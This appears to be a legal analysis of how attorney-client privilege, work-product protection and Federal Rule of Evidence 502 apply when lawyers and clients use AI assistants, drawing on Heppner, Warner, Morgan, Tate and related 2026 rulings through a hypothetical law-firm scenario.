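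The footnote and the remark about counsel's direction carry different weight from the holding, which is that a person who consults a public AI platform on his own initiative during a criminal investigation gets no privilege for the exchange. Rakoff gave the lack of a lawyer and the lack of confidentiality as separate reasons. The footnote answers an argument that Heppner's lawyers had made only in passing, and in it Rakoff assumed, without finding, that some of the information was privileged. The remark about counsel's direction is an aside, since nobody had directed Heppner, and Rakoff hedged it with "might arguably". No part of the decision binds another judge, even in the same courthouse. The Washington Legal Foundation (2026) lists questions the decision left open, including a lawyer's own use of AI, a tool that isn't public, and a provider with a different privacy policy. All three apply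 to a law firm with an enterprise assistant.

Lawyers disagree about how far the footnote reaches. Akerman, a law firm, warns that the waiver could extend to the original client-lawyer conversations that led to the advice. That goes further than anything Rakoff wrote, since the government had asked only for the 31 documents. Roth and Wexler err in the other direction by describing *Heppner* as a ruling that the exchanges were never privileged, not a ruling about waiver. Their description fits the main text but leaves out the footnote. If another judge adopted the footnote and applied it to a law firm's upload, the Alder memo itself would be at risk.

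### Whether a model is a tool

Bridget McCormack, a former chief justice of Michigan, and Shlomo Klapper, who runs a company that sells AI to courts, argue that Rakoff treated Claude as a person. They say that telling a third party ends confidentiality because a person can remember the information, decide to repeat it, or have to testify about it, whereas Claude can't testify or choose to betray a confidence. They would have asked whether the information was privileged before Heppner typed it, and then whether using the software had exposed it to one of those risks. Langan, Herrera and Nugent (2026) summarize and answer this argument in *Gen-AI Functions as an Interlocutor*.

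Langan and colleagues reply that the risk of further disclosure is real when a provider trains on what users type. Researchers have repeatedly extracted training text from language models, including names and phone numbers from GPT-2. In a January 2026 study, they extracted large portions of copyrighted books from commercial models such as Claude 3.7 Sonnet. Langan and colleagues also note that some assistants now keep a memory of earlier conversations, which a court could order the provider to produce.

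The reply about memory isn't convincing, because a court can also order Google to produce a document stored there. The training argument is better, but it mostly concerns small probabilities. Extraction works best on text that is distinctive or repeated many times in the training data, as a popular book can be. A memo that a lawyer typed once is much less exposed. Roth and Wexler think damaging details about an identified client are unlikely to reach anyone this way, and Langan and colleagues accept that the risk might be small enough to count as reasonable.

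For the opposing view, Rakoff relied on *Against an AI Privilege*, by Robbins, a law professor at American University. Robbins argues that every recognized privilege depends on a trusting relationship with a human who owes a duty of secrecy and can be punished for breaking it. A lawyer can lose her license for disclosing confidences, but an AI model has no license, and its provider can change the terms of service that contain its promises. Performing the same function as a lawyer isn't enough, because "the law protects relationships, not functionalities."

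This is a good argument against a separate privilege for conversations with AI, which OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, has proposed. It is much weaker against a lawyer who uses AI on a client's file, because the lawyer and client already have the relationship that Robbins wants. He writes that if a firm uses AI inside its own secure environment at counsel's direction, ordinary rules already apply and no new privilege is needed. The essay that Rakoff used to deny Heppner's claim therefore supports a law firm's claim in most circumstances.

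Roth and Wexler would apply a test of necessity rather than classify the chatbot as a tool or a person. The client would have to show, for instance, that using the chatbot to organize her papers was necessary for her lawyer to advise her. They think a chatbot is more than a word processor because people use it to learn things they didn't know, as they would use a consultant. If the word-processor comparison settled the matter, a client could make idle legal questions secret simply by asking them privately. But they say Rakoff was also wrong to treat Claude's lack of a law license as decisive, since Kovel had none either.

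Roth and Wexler also question how much weight Rakoff gave to the lack of direction from counsel. Friendly saw no significant difference between an interpreter supplied by the lawyer and one the client brings along. In *AI and Privilege After United States v. Heppner*, Curl and Kshirsagar (2026) conclude that a defendant who used an AI translator would lose the privilege on Rakoff's reasoning. It would be odd if a client lost the privilege by replacing a human interpreter with a better and cheaper machine. Still, an interpreter only carries the client's words to the lawyer, while Heppner was asking for analysis. Roth and Wexler concede that he might have lost under their test too.

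### Why email and cloud storage don't end the privilege

If other judges applied Rakoff's confidentiality reasoning consistently, it would also threaten privilege for email and cloud documents. Email companies can read the messages on their servers, and their terms usually let them hand over data in some circumstances. Courts still generally accept that clients and lawyers can use such services without losing privilege. They have protected notes that a client kept in Google Docs or Google Slides to prepare for a conversation with her lawyer, without requiring her to prove that she needed the software. Langan and colleagues, who defend *Heppner*, agree that the terms of ordinary cloud services allow similar access and possible disclosure to the government, and that courts have not found that those terms destroy confidentiality.

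Legal research services such as Westlaw offer a closer comparison to an AI assistant because they process a lawyer's query and return an answer, rather than merely storing the query. A lawyer who searches Westlaw for cases on defective brake valves reveals something about a client's problem to its owner, Thomson Reuters. Federal courts have said that research a lawyer does in response to a client's request falls within the privilege.

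This tolerance is partly practical, since almost every lawyer now works through some outside company's computers. It is also a matter of principle, because the sender does not provide the text for the company to learn from, repeat or act on. The ABA's ethics committee relied on similar reasoning about email and parcels in 1999. The New York City Bar Association has argued that changes in technology, and in what it means to "disclose" something, should inform how courts analyze AI.

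Some AI services differ from email in what the provider may do with the text, and training models on it is the main example. It's hard to find a difference that matters between email and a service that doesn't train on customers' data, doesn't let staff read it except for narrow purposes, and discloses it only when the law compels disclosure. Most of the problems Rakoff listed with Anthropic's consumer policy wouldn't apply to such a service. His point that Claude isn't a lawyer would still apply, but it matters only if the privilege claim depends on treating Claude as one.

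### A law firm's assistant, one fact at a time

Suppose Alder's lawyer asks the firm's assistant to compare the supplier's latest offer with the settlement memo and draft advice to Alder. The firm has an enterprise contract under which the provider promises confidentiality, doesn't train on the firm's data and deletes prompts after a short period. Only the lawyers on Alder's matter can retrieve its files.

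The privilege should survive on these facts. The memo was privileged before the lawyer used the assistant, and the provider received it only to help her advise Alder, under a duty to keep it secret. Her question and the draft answer are steps in preparing legal advice, much like her research on Westlaw. If a judge treated the provider as a consultant, she could argue under *Kovel* that she needed its help with a large file. No appellate court appears to have decided the point, so this conclusion is a prediction from older cases.

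The privilege doesn't extend to everything the assistant handles, though. If it retrieves the original supply contract, that contract remains an ordinary business document, and the supplier can still demand it from Alder.

**Who directs the use.** Suppose Alder's purchasing manager types the question instead of the lawyer. If the lawyer told the manager to use the assistant to collect facts for her advice, Rakoff's aside suggests the privilege might apply. According to Sidley's *Generative AI and Privilege* (2026), counsel's direction and a confidential environment bring the exchange closer to meeting the traditional elements of privilege. But direction alone doesn't satisfy *Kovel*, because the party claiming privilege must still show that the help was more than convenient. *Adlman* also suggests putting the instruction in writing beforehand. A short email naming the tool, the task and the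 legal question would be much better evidence than an affidavit written two years later.

If the manager asks on his own whether the supplier has a good claim, the enterprise contract doesn't make the exchange privileged. Bloomberg Government's *Heppner Shows Attorney-Client Privilege’s Fragility in AI Era* reaches this conclusion about nonlawyers generally. A business-grade service meets the confidentiality requirement, but the exchange still isn't between a lawyer and a client, and its purpose isn't to get a lawyer's advice. Roth and Wexler would at least let Alder try to prove that the lawyer needed what the manager produced. That would be hard if the manager never sent it to her.

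**What the terms allow.** If the terms let the provider train on what the lawyer enters, a judge who follows Rakoff would count this heavily against confidentiality. Roth and Wexler would not treat training as fatal, because they don't think the law makes clients investigate an online service's fine print. That argument is stronger for a frightened defendant than for a law firm, since Opinion 512 tells lawyers to read the terms or consult someone who has. A term letting the provider disclose data in disputes without a subpoena is probably worse for the firm than training, because the provider could then give other people readable text.

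A product's label is little evidence that using it preserves privilege. Jacklin-Levin (2026), in *Watch out for AI’s potential impact on legal privilege*, writes about South African law, but her advice applies elsewhere too. She says a closed system must be closed by contract as well as technically. The provider must owe a duty of confidentiality and must not train on inputs, and the organization must strictly control access.

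A lawyer who pastes the memo into a consumer chatbot may create a conflict between the lawyer's interests and the client's. Under the rule that only a client can waive privilege, Alder may keep its privilege because it never authorized the disclosure. But the lawyer's best defense against a disciplinary charge might be that Alder impliedly authorized it, as Leben argues for careful use of affordable tools. If a judge accepted that defense and also followed Rakoff on consumer terms, the supplier could argue that Alder had disclosed the memo through its authorized agent. An enterprise contract avoids the conflict because an authorized disclosure that remains confidential doesn't waive privilege.

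The provider's employees might review a prompt that an automated filter has flagged for abuse. If they owe a duty of confidentiality and read prompts only to check for abuse, their access resembles that of an email company's technicians and should do little to weaken a claim of privilege. A judge could be less willing to uphold privilege if the contract let the provider's product teams browse customers' conversations for ideas.

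The case for waiver is weak when the access is inside the firm, because Alder hasn't chosen to tell anyone if Birch's lawyer can retrieve the Alder memo. But once the figure reaches Birch and perhaps the supplier, Alder's lawyers have to persuade a judge to restore its protection. Although Rule 502, which governs many accidental disclosures in federal litigation, may help them, the supplier's negotiators will still know the figure. The supplier could also argue that Alder's communications don't meet the requirement that they "in fact were" confidential, especially if Alder knew that the firm had opened its files to everyone and did nothing.

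The clearest way to lose the privilege is to give an outsider access to privileged material. If Alder's lawyer shares the assistant's workspace with a public relations adviser or Alder's banker, that person can read the privileged memo and the advice based on it. *Ackert* would still apply, and Alder would have to show why its lawyer needed that person's help to give legal advice.

### Later rulings

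*Heppner* does not appear to have reached an appeals court, and later decisions have mostly not addressed its central problem. Crowell (2026), a law firm that tracks rulings on AI and privilege, lists four cases, none of which concerns a lawyer's use of an enterprise assistant. In the most recent, *Fontainebleau Florida Hotel v. Boteach*, a federal court in Florida held on October 21, 2026 that a party's AI chats have no blanket protection and that he must justify protection for each document. That decision and several others, including *Warner v. Gilbarco* in Michigan, concern work product, which is harder to waive than privilege.

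Jones Walker reports that in *Assini v. Hayward*, decided in June, a New York state judge quashed a subpoena for a litigant's whole ChatGPT account and held that interacting with an AI tool doesn't surrender confidentiality. The holding conflicts with Rakoff's reasoning, although the protection at issue was again work product.

*AI Privilege*, Charlotin's database of rulings, lists nine decisions through May 2026, including one that involves a lawyer's use of AI. In that case, *United States v. Zhuo*, a federal court in upstate New York suggested that legal advice associated with the lawyer's AI use was not privileged. Charlotin's entry gives no details of the tool or its terms, and a suggestion is weak authority. The case is still a reason for firms not to assume that a lawyer's involvement settles the question of privilege.

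Prosecutors can also seek the provider's copy, as they did in *United States v. Kim*. In June 2026 they sought a defendant's ChatGPT records from OpenAI, and his lawyers objected that the records would reveal privileged communications. According to Inner City Press (2026), the judge ordered OpenAI not to respond until she had decided the objection, which she rejected a week later. As Roth and Wexler explain, privilege does not stop the government from seizing material under a valid warrant, though it can limit what investigators may read afterwards. If prosecutors served such a warrant on a law firm's AI provider, the firm might have to rely on the provider to tell it in time.

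### England

English judges have distinguished more sharply between public and closed tools, though so far only in passing. The Upper Tribunal's *UK v Secretary of State for the Home Department* (2026), usually called *Munir*, concerned two immigration cases in which legal representatives had cited decisions that don't exist. One of them, Tahir Mohammed, admitted that he had also put draft client emails and government decision letters into ChatGPT. The judges observed that uploading such documents to an "open source" tool places them "on the internet in the public domain," breaches confidentiality and waives privilege. They considered closed tools such as Microsoft Copilot safe from those risks. Their description is technically wrong, since ChatGPT is not open source and does not publish what users type. Fields argues in *When You Upload, What Have You Disclosed?* that the facts about uploads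 should change how lawyers read the case. The judges also treated the decision letters like the emails, although a letter from the opposing side was never a confidential communication with a lawyer. Sir Colin Birss, who heads the Chancery Division of the High Court, gave a narrower reason in an April 2026 speech. According to Capital Law's *AI and waiver of legal professional privilege*, he thought privilege unlikely to attach to exchanges with public AI systems because they aren't confidential. The High Court doesn't have to follow the Upper Tribunal, but Capital Law would be surprised if it took a different approach.

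## Work-product protection for prompts and AI output

If a judge adopted Rakoff's footnote and ruled that Alder lost its privilege when its lawyers put the settlement memo into an outside company's assistant, the supplier probably still wouldn't get the memo. Alder's lawyers wrote it for a lawsuit, so it is also work product, and work-product protection survives most disclosures that would end a privilege. Work-product protection also fits the questions a lawyer types into an assistant better than privilege does, because she isn't talking to her client.

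### Who can prepare protected material

Work-product protection comes from *Hickman v. Taylor* (1947). After a tugboat sank, a lawyer for its owners interviewed the survivors, and the Supreme Court refused to make him hand over what he had collected to the lawyer for a drowned crewman's family. Some courts then protected only material that lawyers had written. In *Morgan v. V2X, Inc.*, a federal magistrate judge's order from Colorado, Dominguez Braswell (2026) traces the end of that limit to the 1970 amendments to the Federal Rules of Civil Procedure, whose drafters wanted to protect what the parties themselves prepare.

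Rule 26(b)(3)(A) protects documents and other items prepared for a current or expected lawsuit "by or for another party or its representative." Alder's settlement memo qualifies, and so would a timeline that Alder's purchasing manager drew up for the case. Alder's standard purchase agreement doesn't, because Alder would have written it even without a lawsuit.

The protection has two levels. An opponent can get ordinary work product by showing that it has a substantial need for the material and cannot obtain the equivalent without undue hardship. If Alder's lawyer interviewed a warehouse foreman who has since died, the supplier might be able to get her notes of what he saw. But under Rule 26(b)(3)(B), the judge would still have to protect opinion work product, which covers her mental impressions, conclusions, opinions and legal theories, so the supplier would not get her remark that the foreman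 would have made a poor witness.

According to Dominguez Braswell, only lawyers and other representatives get the stronger work-product protection, while a party's own thoughts about the case get ordinary protection. The same question to an assistant may therefore be harder to obtain if Alder's lawyer typed it than if the purchasing manager did.

### Disclosure to an adversary

Unlike privilege, which protects confidences, the work-product rule exists to stop one side from reading the other side's preparation. A party therefore waives protection by giving the material to an adversary, or by sharing it in a way that makes an adversary much more likely to get it. Federal appeals courts settled on this test decades before people began asking chatbots legal questions.

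If Alder's lawyer shows the settlement memo to Alder's banker, she may well waive attorney-client privilege, as *Ackert* suggests. The memo remains work product, however, because the banker has no reason to pass it to the supplier. If the lawyer loads the memo into an online workspace that the supplier's lawyers can also open, she probably loses both protections.

A party can lose work-product protection by giving documents to an adversary other than its opponent in the current lawsuit. In *In re Qwest* (2006), the federal appeals court in Denver held that a company could not withhold documents from the people suing it after giving those documents to federal agencies investigating it.

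### Two questions that commentators run together

When an opponent demands someone's AI conversations, the judge has to decide whether the material is work product and, if so, whether using the tool waived the protection. Schwegmann and Barnes (2026), in *What the Feds Took, Texas May Protect*, sort the recent rulings by these two questions, which clears up most of the apparent conflict. For example, the law firm Foley & Lardner describes *Heppner* as holding that sharing material with AI waives work-product protection, but Judge Rakoff didn't decide that question. He found that the reports weren't work product, and his footnote about waiver concerns only privileged information.

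| Ruling | Who used the tool | Is it work product? | Did using the tool waive protection? | Reasoning |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| *United States v. Heppner* (federal court, New York, February 2026) | A criminal defendant with lawyers, acting on his own | No | Not decided | His lawyers hadn't asked for the reports, which didn't reflect their strategy |
| *Warner v. Gilbarco* (federal court, Michigan, February 2026) | A woman suing her former employer without a lawyer | Yes | No | The rule covers a party's own preparation; AI programs are tools, so no adversary received anything |
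| *Morgan v. V2X* (federal court, Colorado, March 2026) | A man suing his former employer without a lawyer | Yes, but not the name of the tool | No | The rule covers parties; a provider is very unlikely to pass the material to an adversary |
| *Tate Group Automotive v. Legacy Automotive Capital* (Texas Business Court, June 2026) | An executive whose company had lawyers, acting on his own | Mostly; the judge ordered some pages produced | No | The Texas rule covers a party's own mental impressions; follows *Warner* and *Morgan* on waiver |
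| *Assini v. Hayward* (New York state court, June 2026) | A defendant without a lawyer | Yes | No | Finds *Morgan* persuasive |

The courts really disagree only about the first question, and mainly about people who have a lawyer but use AI without telling her.

Rakoff assumed for the sake of argument that Heppner had prepared his reports in anticipation of litigation. But Heppner's lawyers had conceded that the reports did not reflect their strategy when he wrote them, though they affected it later. Heppner relied on *Shih v. Petal Card* (2021), in which a magistrate judge in the same court let a plaintiff withhold messages she wrote while preparing her case, without proof that a lawyer had directed the work. Rakoff disagreed with that decision because, in his view, the doctrine exists to give lawyers a private space to think.

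Dominguez Braswell gave two reasons for not following Rakoff. One was that *Heppner* was a criminal case, to which Rule 26(b)(3) doesn't apply. The law firm Paul Weiss also notes that work-product protection is narrower in criminal cases. The distinction is a good reason, but it might not persuade Rakoff, who rejected the reasoning in *Shih* even though it was a civil case. The wording of the rule is the better argument, because a judge who required a lawyer's involvement in a civil case would have to explain what "by or for another party" means.

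Her other reason was that a person without a lawyer is both party and advocate. That reasoning doesn't help Alder's purchasing manager. In *Think Before You Prompt*, a guest post on a law firm's blog, Lanphear points out that *Morgan* leaves open whether a company's employee is protected when he uses AI without a lawyer's direction, although the text of the rule would support protecting him.

*Tate* comes closest to the manager's situation. Kris Tate had used ChatGPT to think through a commercial dispute in which his company had lawyers. Judge Grant Dorfman read the conversations privately and protected most of them under Texas Rule 192.5, which covers material prepared "by or for a party." ACEDS's *Your Protective Order Wasn't Written for ChatGPT* (2026) treats that wording as an outlier and warns lawyers not to rely on *Tate* outside Texas. But the federal rule has nearly the same wording,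 as Schwegmann and Barnes point out, so a federal judge in a civil case could find Dorfman's reading persuasive. The better reason for caution is that his ruling is a minute entry, which isn't final, and the parties could ask him to reconsider it.

Lee, Ryan and colleagues (2026), in *When Your Litigation Team Uses ChatGPT*, call *Heppner* the lone outlier and say that all four civil decisions distinguish it by the gap between party and lawyer. That can't be right about *Warner*, which was issued the same day Judge Rakoff ruled from the bench in *Heppner*. *Tate* involved the same gap as *Heppner* but reached the opposite result. The courts disagree, and no appeals court has yet resolved the question.

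Judges have tended to follow *Morgan* since then. Charlotin lists *Tym v. Cerno*, an April 2026 ruling from New Mexico that applied *Morgan*'s reasoning to another litigant without a lawyer. But winning the general argument for protection may not be enough. The October ruling in *Fontainebleau* required a party to justify protection document by document, and Dorfman had similarly worked page by page.

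### Why using the tool doesn't waive protection

All four civil courts in the table rejected waiver, though some gave better reasons than others. In *Warner*, the defendants wanted everything about the plaintiff's use of AI in the lawsuit. Magistrate Judge Anthony Patti replied that AI programs "are tools, not persons," even if a provider has staff behind them. He also thought the defendants' theory would destroy work-product protection "in nearly every modern drafting environment." According to Paul Weiss, he didn't discuss any provider's terms.

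The practical question is whether using the program makes the opponent more likely to see a document. Calling the program a tool doesn't answer this by itself, because a tool can still send a document to someone. Dominguez Braswell accepted that consumer AI companies collect users' data for training and other purposes, but found it highly unlikely that the information would reach an adversary "absent some legal process to compel it."

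An opponent could answer that the possibility of legal process is enough for waiver. In *Assini v Hayward*, the plaintiffs subpoenaed OpenAI for the ChatGPT material of a defendant, John Recchio. The amended subpoena was narrower than the whole-account demand that Lee and colleagues describe. It covered prompts, uploads and answers that he had used for filings and communications in the case, or that referred to the plaintiffs, their company or the dispute. Fischer (2026) quashed it. If the possibility of a subpoena were enough for waiver, the protection would disappear whenever an opponent asked for the material, which is the only situation it exists for.

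Her opinion is otherwise weak authority. The passages she quoted from *Morgan* are mostly about whether users can reasonably expect privacy, which matters more for privilege than for work product, and she left out the part about adversaries. She also cited New York's test, which requires that material be prepared "solely in anticipation of litigation," without explaining how Recchio's prompts met it.

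Waiver is a more serious risk when the government is the adversary. The Anthropic policy in *Heppner* let the company disclose user data to regulators. Midpage's *AI on Trial in New York* suggests that such a term may make disclosure to the adversary more likely in a criminal case. The point is sound, although Midpage sells research tools to lawyers and has an interest in drawing attention to competitors' terms. A firm defending a client in a federal investigation should want a contract that allows disclosure to the government only when the law compels it.

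Consumer terms shouldn't make the same difference in an ordinary commercial dispute. Reyes (2026), in *Work Product Is Not for Sale*, adds that it would be unfair if typing into a consumer chatbot automatically waived protection, because companies with enterprise contracts would keep it while people who couldn't afford a lawyer or a better subscription would lose it. He asks why ChatGPT should be treated differently from Google Docs, where nobody thinks a party's notes lose protection because they are stored on Google's servers.

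The argument that using the firm's assistant waives work-product protection is therefore weak even if the provider's terms are mediocre, and weaker still if the contract prohibits training on the firm's data and keeps retention short.

### The lawyer's own prompts

None of the people who wrote the prompts in the five rulings was a lawyer. A lawyer's own prompts are easier to protect because she prepares them herself, which would satisfy even Rakoff's test. Arnold & Porter's *Emerging Framework on AI Prompts, Privilege and Discovery* (2026) accordingly sorts the decisions partly by whether a party or its counsel wrote the prompts.

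The leading cases on lawyers' prompts come from copyright suits against AI companies. In *Tremblay v. OpenAI* (2024), the plaintiffs tested ChatGPT before suing and used some of the results in their complaint. They gave OpenAI the prompts behind those results, and OpenAI asked for the rest. The federal court in Northern California held that the prompts were opinion work product because, as Lanphear explains, they showed the lawyers' mental impressions and opinions about how to question the tool. The unused prompts, the account data and the test results all stayed protected, according to the National Law Review.

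The same court followed *Tremblay* in *Concord Music Group v. Anthropic* (May 2025). Music publishers had investigated Claude while preparing their case and handed over roughly 5,000 pairs of prompts and outputs that they relied on in their filings. Anthropic wanted all the others, including those that didn't support the publishers' claims. The court refused because a waiver should extend only as far as needed to correct an unfair advantage.

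The publishers lost more protection in December. They had tested whether users could get around Claude's guardrails, the safeguards meant to stop certain outputs, and planned to have a witness testify about the tests. The court held that the planned testimony waived protection for the prompts the witness had received, including any that counsel had supplied, and for the resulting outputs. Prompts that had stayed with the lawyers remained protected. Under what courts call the sword-and-shield rule, a party can't use material to prove its case and then hide the same material from the other side.

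In *T.B. v. Big Brothers Big Sisters of New York City* (August 2025), a New York state judge ordered production of an entire ChatGPT exchange after the plaintiff's lawyer disclosed part of the transcript during a deposition.

Under these cases, a firm that cites its assistant's results risks having to disclose how it got them. Suppose Alder's lawyer writes in a brief that the assistant searched 400,000 emails and found no complaint about late deliveries before March. The supplier will want to know what she asked, which emails the index contained and what came back. On the *Concord* approach, she should expect to disclose at least that query and its results, and under *T.B.* possibly the rest of the conversation.

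She might do worse than the publishers did. Anthropic could run its own tests on Claude, so it lost little by not seeing the publishers' unsuccessful ones. The supplier can't search Alder's email, so a judge might correct the unfairness by ordering her to disclose other searches on the same subject, including any that did find complaints. She would be safer relying on the emails themselves and leaving the assistant out of the brief.

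In the copyright cases, the plaintiffs' side typed its prompts into a product run by the company it was suing. This comes close to disclosure to an adversary, yet the court protected the unused prompts. A firm that sues an AI provider shouldn't rely on that protection and would do better to prepare the case with another company's model or one on its own servers.

### What the assistant's log reveals

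If the supplier's lawyers learn that Alder's lawyers use an assistant, they may ask for its log. The stored prompts and answers differ, so a judge who reviews them page by page, as Dorfman did, could reach different results for different entries.

Some log entries plainly reveal the lawyer's strategy. If she asks for the weakest point in Alder's argument about the delivery deadline, both her question and the answer show what she is worried about. This exchange has the strongest claim to opinion work product of any in the log.

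Other entries only repeat facts. A lawyer might ask for a list of the supplier's March invoices in date order, which anyone could make from the invoices. Reyes notes that under Texas law, ordinary business records don't become work product because somebody later has an AI tool summarize them. But the lawyer had the list made for the case, so it probably gets ordinary work-product protection, and the supplier could hardly claim a substantial need for a list of its own invoices.

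Many questions fall in between, because a request for facts can show which facts the lawyer cares about. A search for every email before March 3 that mentions brake valves shows the supplier that the date matters. One such search reveals little, but forty in order would read like an outline of the case. The reasoning in *Tremblay* covers these prompts well, even though each one asks only for facts.

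AI outputs are more exposed to discovery than prompts. Spencer Fane's *Courts Begin Shielding AI Prompts and Outputs From Discovery* (2026) predicts that opponents will call the outputs factual compilations, which get only ordinary work-product protection. Opponents will sometimes be right. If the assistant summarized the dead foreman's interview, the supplier may have a substantial need for what he said. The lawyer can improve her position by keeping her instructions and assessments separate from the factual summary, so that a judge can release the summary without them.

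A retrieval-augmented assistant also records which passages it found for each question. In *Sporck v. Peil* (1985), the Third Circuit protected a lawyer's selection of documents from among thousands because the selection revealed the lawyer's view of the case. An assistant's list of passages has a weaker claim to protection, since software chose them by similarity. But a reader could often infer the question from the list, and the documents the lawyer then saved or marked reflect the lawyer's own judgment.

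*Tate* points the other way on a similar issue. Dorfman protected the conversations but ordered the company to identify every document from discovery that it had fed into ChatGPT. ACEDS observes that such a list shows an opponent which documents a party thought important. If Alder's lawyers hand-picked thirty of the supplier's documents, the list would reveal their thinking, and they could cite *Sporck* against disclosing it. But the supplier would learn nothing from the list if they had indexed everything it produced.

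Courts have been least protective of basic facts about AI use. In *Morgan*, the plaintiff had to name any tool he had used with confidential information, because he couldn't explain how the name would reveal his strategy. *Tremblay* protected account data, but those plaintiffs had used the accounts for the testing itself. Law360's *Midjourney Faces Discovery Limits Into Studios' AI Use* reports that a California magistrate judge ordered the film studios suing the image generator Midjourney for copyright infringement to produce some data on their own AI use, but found their opponent's broader requests irrelevant or shielded. A firm should assume that an opponent can learn which product it uses. Prompts for a testifying expert are even riskier. Minerva26's *The AI Prompts Your Expert Created Just Became Required Disclosures* (2026) reports a ruling that prompts used to choose an expert's documents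 are part of the basis for her opinions.

Entries unconnected with a lawsuit get no work-product protection, though privilege may cover some of them. If a firm's lawyer drafts Alder's next supply contract in the same conversation as her trial strategy, an opponent could dispute protection for the whole thread, especially in New York, where the material must be prepared solely for litigation. Spencer Fane advises keeping litigation work in dedicated accounts and clearly labeled matters. An assistant that recorded a matter number with each query would do much of this automatically. It would also give the firm evidence of why each entry exists, which the firm needs because the party claiming protection has to prove that it applies.

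Birch's log presents the hardest problem because it contains Alder's settlement ceiling. If Birch's own supplier sued and demanded the log, Birch could claim protection for its lawyer's question and for the answer, which she obtained for Birch's case. But Rule 26(b)(3) protects material prepared by or for "another party," and Alder would not be a party to that lawsuit, so it would have to rely on privilege or ask the judge for a protective order. It could do neither unless someone told it that the log contained its ceiling.

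## Federal Rule of Evidence 502 and accidental disclosure

Lawyers can also lose control of a privileged document by accidentally giving it to their opponent. In a lawsuit with hundreds of thousands of emails, each side gives the other what it has asked for and holds back what is privileged, but some privileged documents are nearly always handed over by mistake. Rule 502 of the Federal Rules of Evidence governs whether such a disclosure waives privilege. Congress enacted it in 2008, when lawyers were spending huge sums checking every page for fear that one mistake would waive privilege for everything on the same subject.

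Rule 502 protects a firm fairly well when an AI tool lets privileged documents through to an opponent, but much less when the firm uploads a client's file to an AI provider.

### What each part does

The Federal Rules of Evidence's *Rule 502. Attorney-Client Privilege and Work Product; Limitations on Waiver* covers only attorney-client privilege and work product. JMBM (2020) reports that one judge refused the parties' proposed order extending the rule to confidential business documents.

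Part (a) limits how far a waiver spreads. If Alder waives privilege by disclosing a document in a federal case, the waiver extends to undisclosed material only if it was intentional, the disclosed and undisclosed material concern the same subject, and they "ought in fairness to be considered together." Suppose Alder's lawyers show the court one page of a legal opinion, which concludes that Alder could end the supply contract, but withhold the next page, which explains why a judge might disagree. The supplier can demand the second page. According to the committee, an accidental disclosure can never cause a subject-matter waiver.

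Under Rule 502(b), an inadvertent disclosure doesn't waive protection if the holder of the privilege took reasonable steps to prevent it and promptly took reasonable steps to correct it. Before the rule, a few courts treated every inadvertent disclosure as a waiver, while a few others found a waiver only if the disclosure was intentional. The committee chose the middle position, which most courts already held.

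**Rule 502(c)** covers a disclosure in a state proceeding that later comes up in federal court. If no state judge has issued an order on waiver, the federal judge applies Rule 502 or the state's own law, whichever protects the document better. Alder would keep its protection if either one excused the mistake.

Rule 502(d) lets a federal court order that a disclosure "connected with the litigation pending before the court" does not waive privilege or work-product protection. The order also binds people outside the case, in every other federal and state proceeding. It can excuse a disclosure however careless the lawyers were, and it can cover intentional disclosures too. Crowell & Moring's *Court Invokes FRE 502(d) to Permit Intentional Production of Privileged Materials* (2012) reports that a magistrate judge in *Chevron v. Weinberg Group* let a company knowingly produce documents it claimed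 were privileged. The committee had in mind "claw-back" arrangements, in which each side returns privileged documents on request, and "quick peek" arrangements, in which one side looks through documents before the other has checked them for privilege.

Under **Part (e)**, a private agreement binds only the people who make it unless a court puts it in an order. If Alder and the supplier agree to return each other's documents, a bank that sues Alder next year can still argue that Alder waived its privilege. An agreement may not protect the material even between the parties. EDRM's *Inadvertent Production of Work Product Did Not Waive Protection* (2026) describes *Aerosonic v. Joby*, a Florida case in which the judge found no waiver under the parties' agreement, but Joby still overcame work-product protection by showing a substantial need for the material.

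### Returning the documents

Federal Rule of Civil Procedure 26(b)(5)(B) governs how the recipient handles a document while a judge decides about waiver. Once the other side gives notice that the document is privileged, the recipient must promptly return it, set it aside or destroy it, along with any copies. The recipient can't use or disclose it until the judge has ruled, and must try to get back any copies already passed on. A recipient who thinks the claim is wrong can give the document to the judge under seal and ask for a decision.

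These duties begin with a notice, so they don't help a party that hasn't spotted its mistake. Model Rule 4.4(b) partly fills this gap by requiring a lawyer who receives a document relating to her client's case, and who knows or reasonably should know that it was sent by accident, to promptly tell the sender. The rule doesn't require her to return it. Delaware Litigation's *Chancery Finds Waiver of Privilege Despite Inadvertent Disclosure* (2025) points out that whether the sender can get it back depends on case law.

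Retrieval makes both duties harder. If the supplier's lawyers have loaded Alder's production into their own assistant, they must also delete the privileged memo from its index and log, or the assistant could go on using the memo after they have promised to stop. A lawyer who reads only the assistant's summaries may never see the stamp that should have prompted her to call Alder's lawyers.

### Why an upload usually falls outside the rule

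Rule 502(a) and (b) apply to disclosures made in a federal proceeding or to a federal office or agency. A lawyer who pastes the Alder memo into a chatbot, or a firm that indexes it on a provider's servers, has given it to a private company. To decide whether that upload waived privilege, a judge would normally apply the common law on disclosure to outsiders, which Rule 502 doesn't replace.

This difference could hurt Alder. If its lawyers accidentally send the memo to the supplier during a federal case, they know which three conditions they must meet, and part (a) prevents any waiver from extending to their other advice. Neither protection applies automatically to an upload. A judge who followed Rakoff's footnote in *Heppner* could find a waiver without asking how careful the lawyers were. The judge could still use the fairness test in part (a) to decide how far that waiver extends, but the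 rule doesn't require it.

The remedies in Rule 502(b) don't work for every upload. In *Jeffries v. Harcros Chemicals*, a Kansas case from March 2026, the court thought it "practically impossible" to claw back data from an open AI tool that had trained on it, according to Kilpatrick's *Protective Orders in the Age of Generative AI*. A provider that keeps files separate and doesn't train on them can delete them.

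### The unprotected link in *Harleysville*

A 2017 insurance case from Virginia shows how judges may treat a file that someone accidentally leaves open online. After a funeral home burned down, the insurer, Harleysville, suspected arson and went to court to avoid paying. An investigator at its parent company put a video of the fire in a folder on Box, a file-sharing service, and emailed the link to the National Insurance Crime Bureau, a nonprofit that fights insurance fraud. Seven months later he put the whole claims file in the same folder for Harleysville's lawyers. He didn't realize that the old link still worked and gave access to everything in the folder.

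The funeral home's lawyers subpoenaed the bureau, found the email and clicked the link. They noticed that some of the documents were marked privileged, called the state bar's ethics hotline, decided that Harleysville had waived its protection, and read the file without telling Harleysville. Harleysville's lawyers discovered this four months later, when they found their own file among the documents the other side had produced.

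In February, the magistrate judge, Pamela Sargent, held that Harleysville had waived both privilege and work-product protection by putting the file on a site with no password, according to CloudNine's *Putting Information on File Share Site without Protection Waives Privilege, Court Rules*. She compared this to leaving a legal file on a bench. She refused to disqualify the funeral home's lawyers, since any replacements could have read the same material, but she fined them for keeping quiet about the file.

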